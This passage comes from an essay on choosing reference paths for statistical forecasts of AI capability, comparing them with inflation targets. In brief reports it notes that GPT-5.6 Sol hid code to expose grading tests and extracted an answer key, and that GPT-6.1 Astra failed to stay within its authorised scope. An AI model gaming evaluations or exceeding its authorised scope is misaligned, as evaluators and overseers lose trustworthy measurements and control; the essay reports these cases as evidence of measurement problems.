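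The acceleration METR found at Anthropic may be another change of speed. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic who looked only at the public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth.

If AI progress jumps once and then returns to its old rate, it stays a constant distance above the frozen line, and a deviation term like the one in the inflation model can estimate that distance. If the slope has doubled, the distance grows every month. Anthropic also uses its own version of Epoch's index, and a line frozen on one version is not a reference path for the other. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch's.

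A frozen trend line is public and easy to check, and its publisher has little to gain from any particular slope. But it adds no information to the past data, whereas forecasters could learn something from an inflation target about what the central bank would do next. A model that already estimates the trend therefore counts the older data twice if it also includes the line. Its forecast then responds more slowly to any change in the pace of progress, which is useful if the change is a false alarm and harmful if it lasts.

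### A published scenario

A scenario can cover many quantities at once and can let growth speed up along the way. The best known for AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after he left OpenAI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the contributors summarises the story: AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. As a reference path, the scenario is

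$$x^*(t)=s(t),$$

where $s(t)$ is the value that it gives for date $t$. There is no equation behind $s$, only a list of values. By the end of 2026, for example, AI makes research on AI software go 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares real progress with this list. A pace of 100% means that a quantity has kept up with the scenario, and 50% means that it has moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation stood at $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the scenario's leading company had reached in June. Counting from April, the rise took about six months in reality and two or three in the scenario, a pace of between a third and a half. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

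The project combined the results by category to get a single figure. This gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method, and the project settled on roughly 65%. Combining the 15 individual predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project rejected those figures to avoid giving so much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from the project removing its predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 from the list. At least one of those predictions was too high. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, but the best model scored 74.5%.

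A pace converts a date in the scenario into a date in reality. If the scenario puts an event at date $S$, and reality has moved at pace $p$ since publication at $t_0$, the event falls at

$$T=t_0+\frac{S-t_0}{p}.$$

The project applies this to its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It counts from April 2025, written as 2025.25, places the milestone at the start of 2027, and takes a pace of 75%:

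$$2025.25+\frac{2027-2025.25}{0.75}=2025.25+2.33=2027.58.$$

The result is around the start of August 2027. The next table shows the same calculation for other paces and for superintelligence, which comes out at the start of 2028.

| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
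| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The calculation assumes that the pace will not change. When the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence at a 65% pace shifted six months to a year later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

If a forecaster re-estimates the pace every quarter and stretches the scenario to match, they make a new forecast each quarter and the path is no longer fixed. To keep it fixed, the forecaster has to leave the scenario unchanged and estimate the gap between it and reality. This gap behaves differently from the one in the inflation model. Suppose the scenario's time horizon doubles every four months and reality moves at 75% of that pace. The scenario is ahead by 0.75 doublings after one year and by 1.5 after two. The inflation model's best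 guess for next month's deviation is this month's, so a forecaster who used that model unchanged would expect the gap to stop growing and would underestimate it every month.

*AI 2027* was also skewed early. Kokotajlo wrote on X that its authors already expected timelines longer than 2027 when they published it, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. It can still be used as the reference path, as long as the model allows the deviation to differ from zero.

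It is harder to say what the path was. In late 2025, the time horizon was at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the project's original graph, which contained an error. A forecaster using the graph and one using the model would disagree about whether AI was behind schedule. The speed-up of AI research has a similar problem. It fell behind mainly because the project, after publication, lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which was the starting point.

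The scenario has at least stayed fixed while its authors' forecasts changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They moved again after METR's report in November. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland, whose median for an AI that can take over AI research went from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone using the project's latest forecast as an anchor would have had to change it three times within a year.

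Lifland also wrote in November that the acceleration METR had estimated, if correct, was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the project had said that real progress was 10–30% slower than in the scenario. These can both be true because the August figure averages many quantities, while the November one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. The November figure is also uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

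Naam thinks the scenario is increasingly diverging from reality. On his reading of OpenAI's workplace data, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extended METR line would predict. The AI critic Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls the scenario a work of fiction and thinks events are vastly more likely to go some other way. He is surely right that the whole story is improbable, as any detailed story is, but that matters less for a statistical model than Naam's objection. An improbable path can still be a useful reference if progress keeps a steady relation to it, but if Naam is right, that relation depends on whether one measures benchmarks or actual work.

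### A developer's announced goal

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely. OpenAI repeated the March 2028 date in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

A goal of this kind is a single point, and a model needs a path. The forecaster can draw a straight line on the logarithmic scale from today's value $x_0$ to the goal's value $x_g$ at date $t_g$:

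$$\log x^*(t)=\log x_0+\frac{t-t_0}{t_g-t_0}\,(\log x_g-\log x_0).$$

OpenAI has given $t_g$ but no $x_g$ on a public scale. Suppose that an automated researcher must complete tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, at 80% reliability. Reaching that level from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 takes 5.7 doublings in 22 months, or one every 3.8 months, which is roughly the recent pace. If the tasks instead take a working year, or 2,000 hours, it takes 9.3 doublings, or one every 2.4 months. Forecasters therefore have to make up $x_g$ themselves, and their choice determines whether the announcement implies that the trend continues or that it accelerates sharply.

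Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* addresses the same difficulty with Anthropic's prediction. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but says it would be better if they were more precise and came with intermediate ones. It then tries to define Anthropic's term "powerful AI" precisely enough that the prediction can be judged true or false, and describes what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to come true. A forecaster would have to do the same for OpenAI's date before using it.

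The goal is informative as a statement of OpenAI's plans, because the company decides how much computing power and how many people to put into automating research, and it knows about models that outsiders have not seen. By its own measurements, OpenAI also met the first goal on time. In September 2026, it announced that it had its research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the test and announced the result itself, which gave it a good deal of room to meet its own deadline. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

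It also has reasons to announce early dates. Marcus accuses *AI 2027* of serving as marketing for companies that want to raise enormous sums by persuading people that AGI is imminent. This criticism applies more strongly to a date that such a company announces itself. But an ambitious deadline can attract investors and still guide engineers' work.

Unlike a central bank's inflation target, OpenAI's goal works in only one direction. A central bank raises interest rates when inflation is too high and lowers them when it is too low. If OpenAI fell behind, it would presumably move staff and computing power to catch up, but if it were a year ahead, it would have no reason under the goal to slow down. The date is therefore more informative about how late an automated researcher might be than about how early, and a symmetric error around it would misrepresent OpenAI's aim.

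### A fixed capability requirement

Forecasters can also fix a target capability level, $R$, and leave the date open. The reference path is then flat, $x^*(t)=R$, and the forecast is the date when projected capability crosses it.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the classic example. Cotra used biological anchors to estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a transformative AI, one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. A human brain may perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person of about thirty has lived for about $10^9$ seconds, so one anchor starts from $10^{24}$ operations. Another starts from the roughly $10^{41}$ operations that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Others lie between these and assume a neural network roughly the size of the brain. Cotra then projected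 hardware prices, algorithms and budgets to estimate when a developer could afford each amount of computation. Her weighted median was around 2050. In 2022, she moved her own median to 2040.

The two extreme anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, so fixing the requirement left most of the uncertainty in place. But it made the disagreement easier to locate, because a critic could accept the projection of computing power and dispute only the requirement.

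The AI Futures Project's model has the same structure. It projects effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and asks how much a company needs for the Automated Coder. Until August 2026, the project set that requirement with time horizons alone. Under steady growth, a required horizon $R$ arrives at

$$T=t_0+d\,\log_2\frac{R}{H_0}.$$

The AI Futures Project sees two problems with this. First, it is unclear which horizon would let a company do without its engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo had already lowered the horizon he requires from three years to one, which makes the date about six months earlier if horizons double every four months. Second, forecasters disagree about how much horizon growth will accelerate.

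The August update therefore added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates the uplift minus one:

$$T=t_0+d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift $U_0$ of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift at the Automated Coder $U_{AC}$ of 20. Uplift minus 1 still has to grow by a factor of 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and leads to May 2028. The date is less sensitive to $U_{AC}$ than to $U_0$. Raising $U_{AC}$ to 32, the full model's median, adds three and a half months, while lowering $U_0$ to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, adds almost two years.

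The evidence for the present uplift is poor. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it considers biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave a geometric mean of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The doubling time also relies on staff surveys. The project compares the April figure with a median of 1.25 from September 2025, which came from thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. A more basic doubt, raised in a reader's comment under the update, is that AI could make engineers twenty times as fast and still be useless without them, so speed may be the wrong evidence for whether a company could lay them off.

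The third method uses revenue. The project finds that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so

$$V=V_0\times 10^{(C-C_0)/15}.$$

The project then guesses what revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The project therefore assumes that revenue will grow fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's has been growing tenfold.

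All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves some caution because the same few people chose every method's parameters, and each method uses the same projection of effective compute. The project's members acknowledge that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his parameters for it.

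### A checklist for reference paths

Before putting any of these paths into a model, a forecaster can check four things. Someone must have stated the path before the data arrived, because otherwise it may only describe the data. The path needs a number for every date the model covers. Those numbers must be on a scale that someone outside the company measures. And somebody should be able and willing to act when progress departs from the path, since otherwise nothing brings it back.

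| Path | Stated before the data | Numeric | Measurable scale | Someone can act on deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or Epoch line, frozen | Yes, for models released later | Yes | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | For some quantities | For some quantities | No |
| OpenAI's March 2028 goal | Yes | Date only | No | Yes, if OpenAI falls behind |
| Required time horizon | Yes, until someone revises it | Level only | Within the range of METR's tasks | No |
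| Required coding uplift | Yes, until someone revises it | Level only | Mostly staff surveys | No |

The last column could change. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor all activity within its AI development. This commits Anthropic to respond to a deviation, but the response protects against fast progress rather than slowing it. OpenAI has come closer to setting a target. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that it published the history of its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and proposed using this measure to pace AI development. If companies or governments agreed on a rate of improvement and enforced it, forecasters could use that rate as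 their reference path. Until then, a frozen trend line meets more of the conditions than the alternatives do, but any model that uses one has to allow for progress that drifts away from it permanently.

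## Why a fixed target is hard to specify for AI

The Bank of England has aimed for 2% inflation since the end of 2003. A reference path for AI capability goes out of date much sooner, often through no fault of the forecaster. The pace of progress changes, models become able to solve even the hardest tasks in the tests, and companies withhold their best models.

### Nobody brings capability back to the path

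When inflation runs above the target, the central bank raises interest rates and the gap shrinks. Suppose that 90% of any gap survives each month and that new shocks of typical size $\sigma$ arrive monthly. The typical gap then settles at

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}}\approx 2.3\,\sigma,$$

however far ahead one looks. If nobody acts on the gap, the shocks pile up, and its typical size after $h$ months is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. That is $4.9\,\sigma$ after two years and $6.9\,\sigma$ after four, with no upper limit.

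For AI, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 doublings of the time horizon a month, a made-up figure. If AI had something like a central bank to steer progress back toward the path, the horizon would typically stay within a factor of 1.4 of it. Without one, the typical gap would be a factor of 2 after two years and 2.6 after four.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR nevertheless found in November that Anthropic's own progress had sped up. Amodei can set Anthropic's pace, but he has no tool like an interest rate that affects every company, and if Anthropic slows down alone, it mostly loses ground to its rivals.

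It can even be unclear whether the target has been missed. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one year. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A central bank, by contrast, has to accept the inflation figure that a statistics office publishes.

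An AI forecaster has no reason to give the reference path more weight at longer horizons, as inflation forecasters do with a target, because nobody is working to bring AI progress back to the path. The forecaster should assume that a gap between the two will last unless the data show it closing, and the forecast's interval has to widen with the horizon. If governments or companies start to enforce a pace, the forecaster can estimate from the data what share of a gap remains after each month and give the path some more weight.

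### A wrong slope compounds

Inflation is a growth rate. A forecaster who assumes 2% when the true average is 3% is one percentage point too low every year, but the error doesn't grow. AI capability is like the price level, where the error accumulates. After ten years of 3% inflation, prices are 10% higher than the 2% path implies.

AI capability grows so much faster than prices that the same kind of mistake becomes serious within months. If the path assumes a doubling time $d_1$ and the true one is $d_2$, the two differ after $t$ months by a factor of

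$$2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{d_2}-\frac{1}{d_1}\right)}.$$

The table compares the two doubling times that forecasters have used most.

| Months ahead | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 times |
| 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold | 5.9 times |
| 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold | 14.5 times |

Even a slope that looks well measured can produce a wide range of forecasts. Ho and colleagues estimated that their capability scale rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the line three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Nearly all of this elevenfold range comes from uncertainty in the slope. The two ends of the slope's interval differ by 0.22 units a year, or 0.66 units over three years, which their conversion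 formula turns into a factor of $e^{3.69\times 0.66}\approx 11$ in the time horizon.

Forecasting the growth rate itself, as inflation forecasters do, works if the rate has a stable average to return to. *METR time horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and nobody knows which rate, if either, is normal. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the later acceleration is a return to an older pace.

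Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration show how unstable a slope can be. Zvi recounts that in the autumn of 2026 they rose from at least 1.5 times the old rate to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data. If the old rate was 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, two years of progress would add 45 points at 1.5 times that rate and 57 at 1.9 times. METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, would give 39 to 90 points.

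The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. Because the jump is already part of today's level, this fit gives 49 points over the next two years. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated trends in many technologies and noted that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. With only about a dozen points on each side of a possible bend, several curves usually fit the data.

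The simplest remedy is to forecast over a shorter period. The four-month and seven-month lines take about nine months to differ by a factor of two, so a forecaster who can accept an error of that size can use either line for that long. For longer forecasts, the model has to treat both the level and the slope of the path as uncertain.

### The scales run out or change

A statistics office can measure inflation at 2% or at 200%, but an AI benchmark stops measuring progress once models pass nearly everything in it. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how somebody then usually writes a harder benchmark whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, which leaves no long-run trend to plot.

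Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected edition with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new edition and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A forecaster who had set a path for this benchmark at launch would have had to redefine the target after 11 months and abandon it after 14.

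METR's time horizons were meant to escape this problem, and did for several years. But to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including some the agent fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. As a result, estimates for strong models can be very imprecise. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so if horizons double every four months, it covers about 15 months of the trend.

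The tasks were only part of the difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to mark its work, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated such attempts, the model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, a difference of at least 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of these values reliable. Adding more hard tasks would not resolve the uncertainty, because the range comes from a decision about what counts as success.

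The software around a model can matter just as much. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Whether Astra had reached a target of, say, 80% depends on which software the target's author had in mind.

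Compared with these ranges, METR's ordinary revisions are small. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old one. Most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress. Because the correction affects recent models most, it also flattens the trend slightly. Over two years, it would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about 4.2 months.

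The November 2026 suite is a larger break. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. A path written for the old suite cannot represent a working week, which is well above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

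When the British government replaced the price index used for its inflation target, it lowered the target from 2.5% to 2%, because the new index usually rose more slowly. An AI forecaster can adjust a reference path in the same way when a new suite replaces an old one, if enough models have scores on both. The forecaster multiplies the old path by the average ratio of the models' horizons on the new suite to their horizons on the old one. This works as long as none of the models used is close to the old suite's ceiling.

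For the capabilities index, a better choice of unit avoids part of the problem. The formula behind it contains only $\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)$, so one can add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or divide them all by $k$ and multiply the slopes by $k$, without changing a single predicted score. Ho and colleagues settle the matter by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also suggest expressing progress as a multiple of the distance between two well-known models:

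$$J=\frac{C-C_{\text{GPT-4}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{GPT-4}}}.$$

Shifting or stretching the scale leaves $J$ unchanged. In the 2025 figures, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so 0.55 units a year is about half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 each year. A path measured in these jumps still depends on the kinds of benchmarks that go into the index.

### AI may change its own rate of progress

Low inflation doesn't make it easier for a central bank to produce even lower inflation. More capable AI may well make it easier to build more capable AI. Suppose that the time horizon takes $d$ months to double now and that each later doubling takes a share $r$ of the time that the one before took. Then $n$ doublings take

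$$T_n=d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months. If AI's help exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, $r$ is 1 and the trend is a straight line on the logarithmic scale. If the help outweighs the difficulty, $r$ is below 1. With a first doubling of four months, two years of progress multiply the horizon by 30 if $r$ is 1.1, by 64 if it is 1, and by 415 if it is 0.9. With 0.9 the formula even gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, so something else would have to limit growth before then.

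Fitting a trend line can't determine $r$ soon enough to be useful. After one year, the horizons predicted by $r = 0.9$ and $r = 1$ differ by a factor of 1.3, while the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of 13. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the latest report is exactly 0.9 times METR's earlier figure of four months, but METR also changed the tasks, which could account for the difference.

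So the forecaster needs evidence about what AI contributes to research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough so far. Infobae reports that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as the individuals in it.

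At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of task. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to its September post, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that required code for running and serving models. The median staff response was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. Yet the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people, according to researchers cited in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

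These figures show that AI helps with research, but a self-sustaining loop needs that help to keep growing. If AI makes research twice as fast and the speedup stays constant, the line becomes steeper but $r$ stays at 1. For $r$ to fall below 1, each gain in capability has to increase the speedup by more than enough to offset the harder problems.

The evidence against such a loop comes largely from tests of agents working alone. METR tested six models on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, people had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. Each agent started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that each 1% takes people roughly $2,500 of work, so the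 same gains would have cost about $2,500 and $3,750 in human work. That estimate is very uncertain, and both models are older than those behind Anthropic's acceleration.

In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, a routine part of METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This fits Naam's objection that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work. Choosing the next idea seems to be the part of research that AI has sped up least, and a loop of AI-driven research would depend on it more as AI took over the rest.

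On this evidence, I would not fix a path at either extreme. A forecaster can use two paths, one with $r$ at 1 and one with $r$ slightly lower, and decide beforehand which findings would shift weight from the first to the second. An agent that designs useful evaluations, or that beats people at equal cost in a contest like METR's, would be better evidence than two more points above the trend line. Even close observers can misjudge how much AI speeds up progress. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

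### Pauses and unreleased models

Inflation figures cover prices that people have already paid, whereas published AI scores cover only some existing models, those that companies chose to release or let outsiders test. Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and none was public when METR reported on 5 November. At a four-month doubling time, a three-month delay puts the public frontier behind the real one by a factor of 1.7.

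A constant delay before models are released lowers the trend line in public data without changing its slope, but a changing delay distorts the slope too. Suppose that horizons double every four months but the wait before release grows from three months to nine over two years. The public record then shows only 18 months of progress over those 24 months, so outsiders would measure a doubling time of 5.3 months and wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

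A pause in training, by contrast, delays the models themselves. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). At the recent pace, a two-week delay lowers the horizon by about 8%, too little to detect in METR's data. A six-month pause across the industry would lower it by a factor of 2.8. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The public's wait was short, since Zvi mentions the release of Astra 6.2 in November.

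Governments can also create a gap. The Decoder notes that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5 when GPT-5.6 Sol appeared. The strongest model on METR's chart was therefore not the strongest one Anthropic had built.

For a path to be useful, the forecaster therefore has to state which models it covers and any assumptions about pauses. For example, the target could be the 80% time horizon of the best publicly released model on METR's November 2026 suite at the end of 2027, provided that no government or group of companies halts frontier training for more than three months. With this condition, the forecaster can set the path aside if training stops for half a year, instead of concluding that progress has become harder. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, but their reason is that officials want to know how a decision would change the outcome.

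The forecast then accounts for the chance of a pause separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a pause that would take up six of the next 24 months. There would be six doublings without a pause and 4.5 with one, so the average is 5.7. But six is still the most likely outcome, and a reader preparing for either case needs the figures of six and 4.5 more than the average.

### The end point moves

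A flat path at a required level needs no assumption about the pace, so it seems to avoid many of these problems, but the required level can change too. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April 2026 he cut his requirement for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A forecaster who has never seen an AI with a time horizon of several hours has to guess what one could do. When such a model arrives, it turns out to be more or less useful than the forecaster expected. That observation changes the estimates of both where AI is now and where it has to be. Central bankers don't have this problem with an inflation target, because two per cent inflation means much the same to them before and after it happens.

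The change matters less than one might think, at least under steady growth. The longest 80% horizon measured that April was 1.5 hours, and we assume a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Requirement | Doubling time | Months until the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 66 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 48 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 42 |

The shorter doubling time in the same update brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by only another six. (His own model lets growth accelerate, so his dates are earlier than these.) Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings regardless of the starting point, whereas a change in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling.

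Larger changes to the target are easy to defend, though. If a working month were enough, the date would be another 14 months earlier. But if Naam is right about real work, a one-year benchmark horizon could be much too short. The survey panels also disagree about what human-level AI means.

A forecaster loses nothing by publishing forecast dates for several requirements side by side, and readers can then choose among them. If the model uses a requirement as a reference path, the forecaster should record the date it was set. If the forecaster later lowers the requirement, they should keep running the old version alongside the new one. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecast moved because AI improved or because the requirement changed.

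### Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmap

A defender of fixed paths can reply that even a path that is wrong or unenforceable can sometimes be useful, because it keeps the forecaster from overreacting to new results. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months after GPT-5.2 with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, twice GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6. Extrapolating from those two points would have given a forecast of a doubling every two months. A path with a four-month doubling time gives 8.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which is well inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so there was little reason to leave the path.

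The best case for a fixed target comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, which held for more than 50 years although no authority enforced it. From the early 1990s the industry also published a roadmap of what each coming generation of chips would require. Waldrop's *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016) describes how the roadmap coordinated hundreds of manufacturers and suppliers. This planning helped make the prediction come true. A company that made lithography machines could invest years ahead because it knew what chipmakers would need and when, and the chipmakers could plan on having the machines.

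METR's chart may have begun to work in a similar way. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizon, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that the curve will keep rising. If investors would lose patience with a company that fell below the curve, that pressure would push progress back towards it.

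However, METR's time-horizon line, like OpenAI's 2028 goal, only discourages companies from falling behind. An AI company that gets ahead of the line wins customers and investors. The semiconductor roadmap also discouraged companies from running ahead, because a chipmaker gained little from being ready two years before its suppliers. The roadmap specified what each supplier should build, which a time horizon of 100 hours does not. Progress in chips was also easier to measure, because engineers could count the components on a chip, while tests of AI need new tasks whenever the old ones become too easy.

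Moore's law was also less fixed than its reputation suggests. In 1975, Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two. A forecast that kept the one-year doubling time would have been 32 times too high by 1985. The industry then revised its roadmap about every two years, and in 2016 it stopped building the roadmap around Moore's law. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in the two years between revisions.

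The comparison fits the inputs to AI better than it fits capability. Chips, power supplies and data centres have long lead times and many suppliers, and companies order them years ahead. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power are predictive, partly because those trends follow from the economics of hardware. A forecaster could hold a path for computing power fixed and separately estimate how much capability each increase brings. That would not have been enough in 2026, when Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled even though its training compute grew no faster than before.

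## Turning survey answers into model inputs

The inflation model takes one number from the panel each month, along with a variance for its error. AI surveys instead produce years, probabilities and benchmark scores, which may be published long after respondents gave them. Before the Kalman filter can use these answers, the forecaster has to convert them into measurements of the quantity the model tracks and estimate how large their errors tend to be.

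### Three surveys

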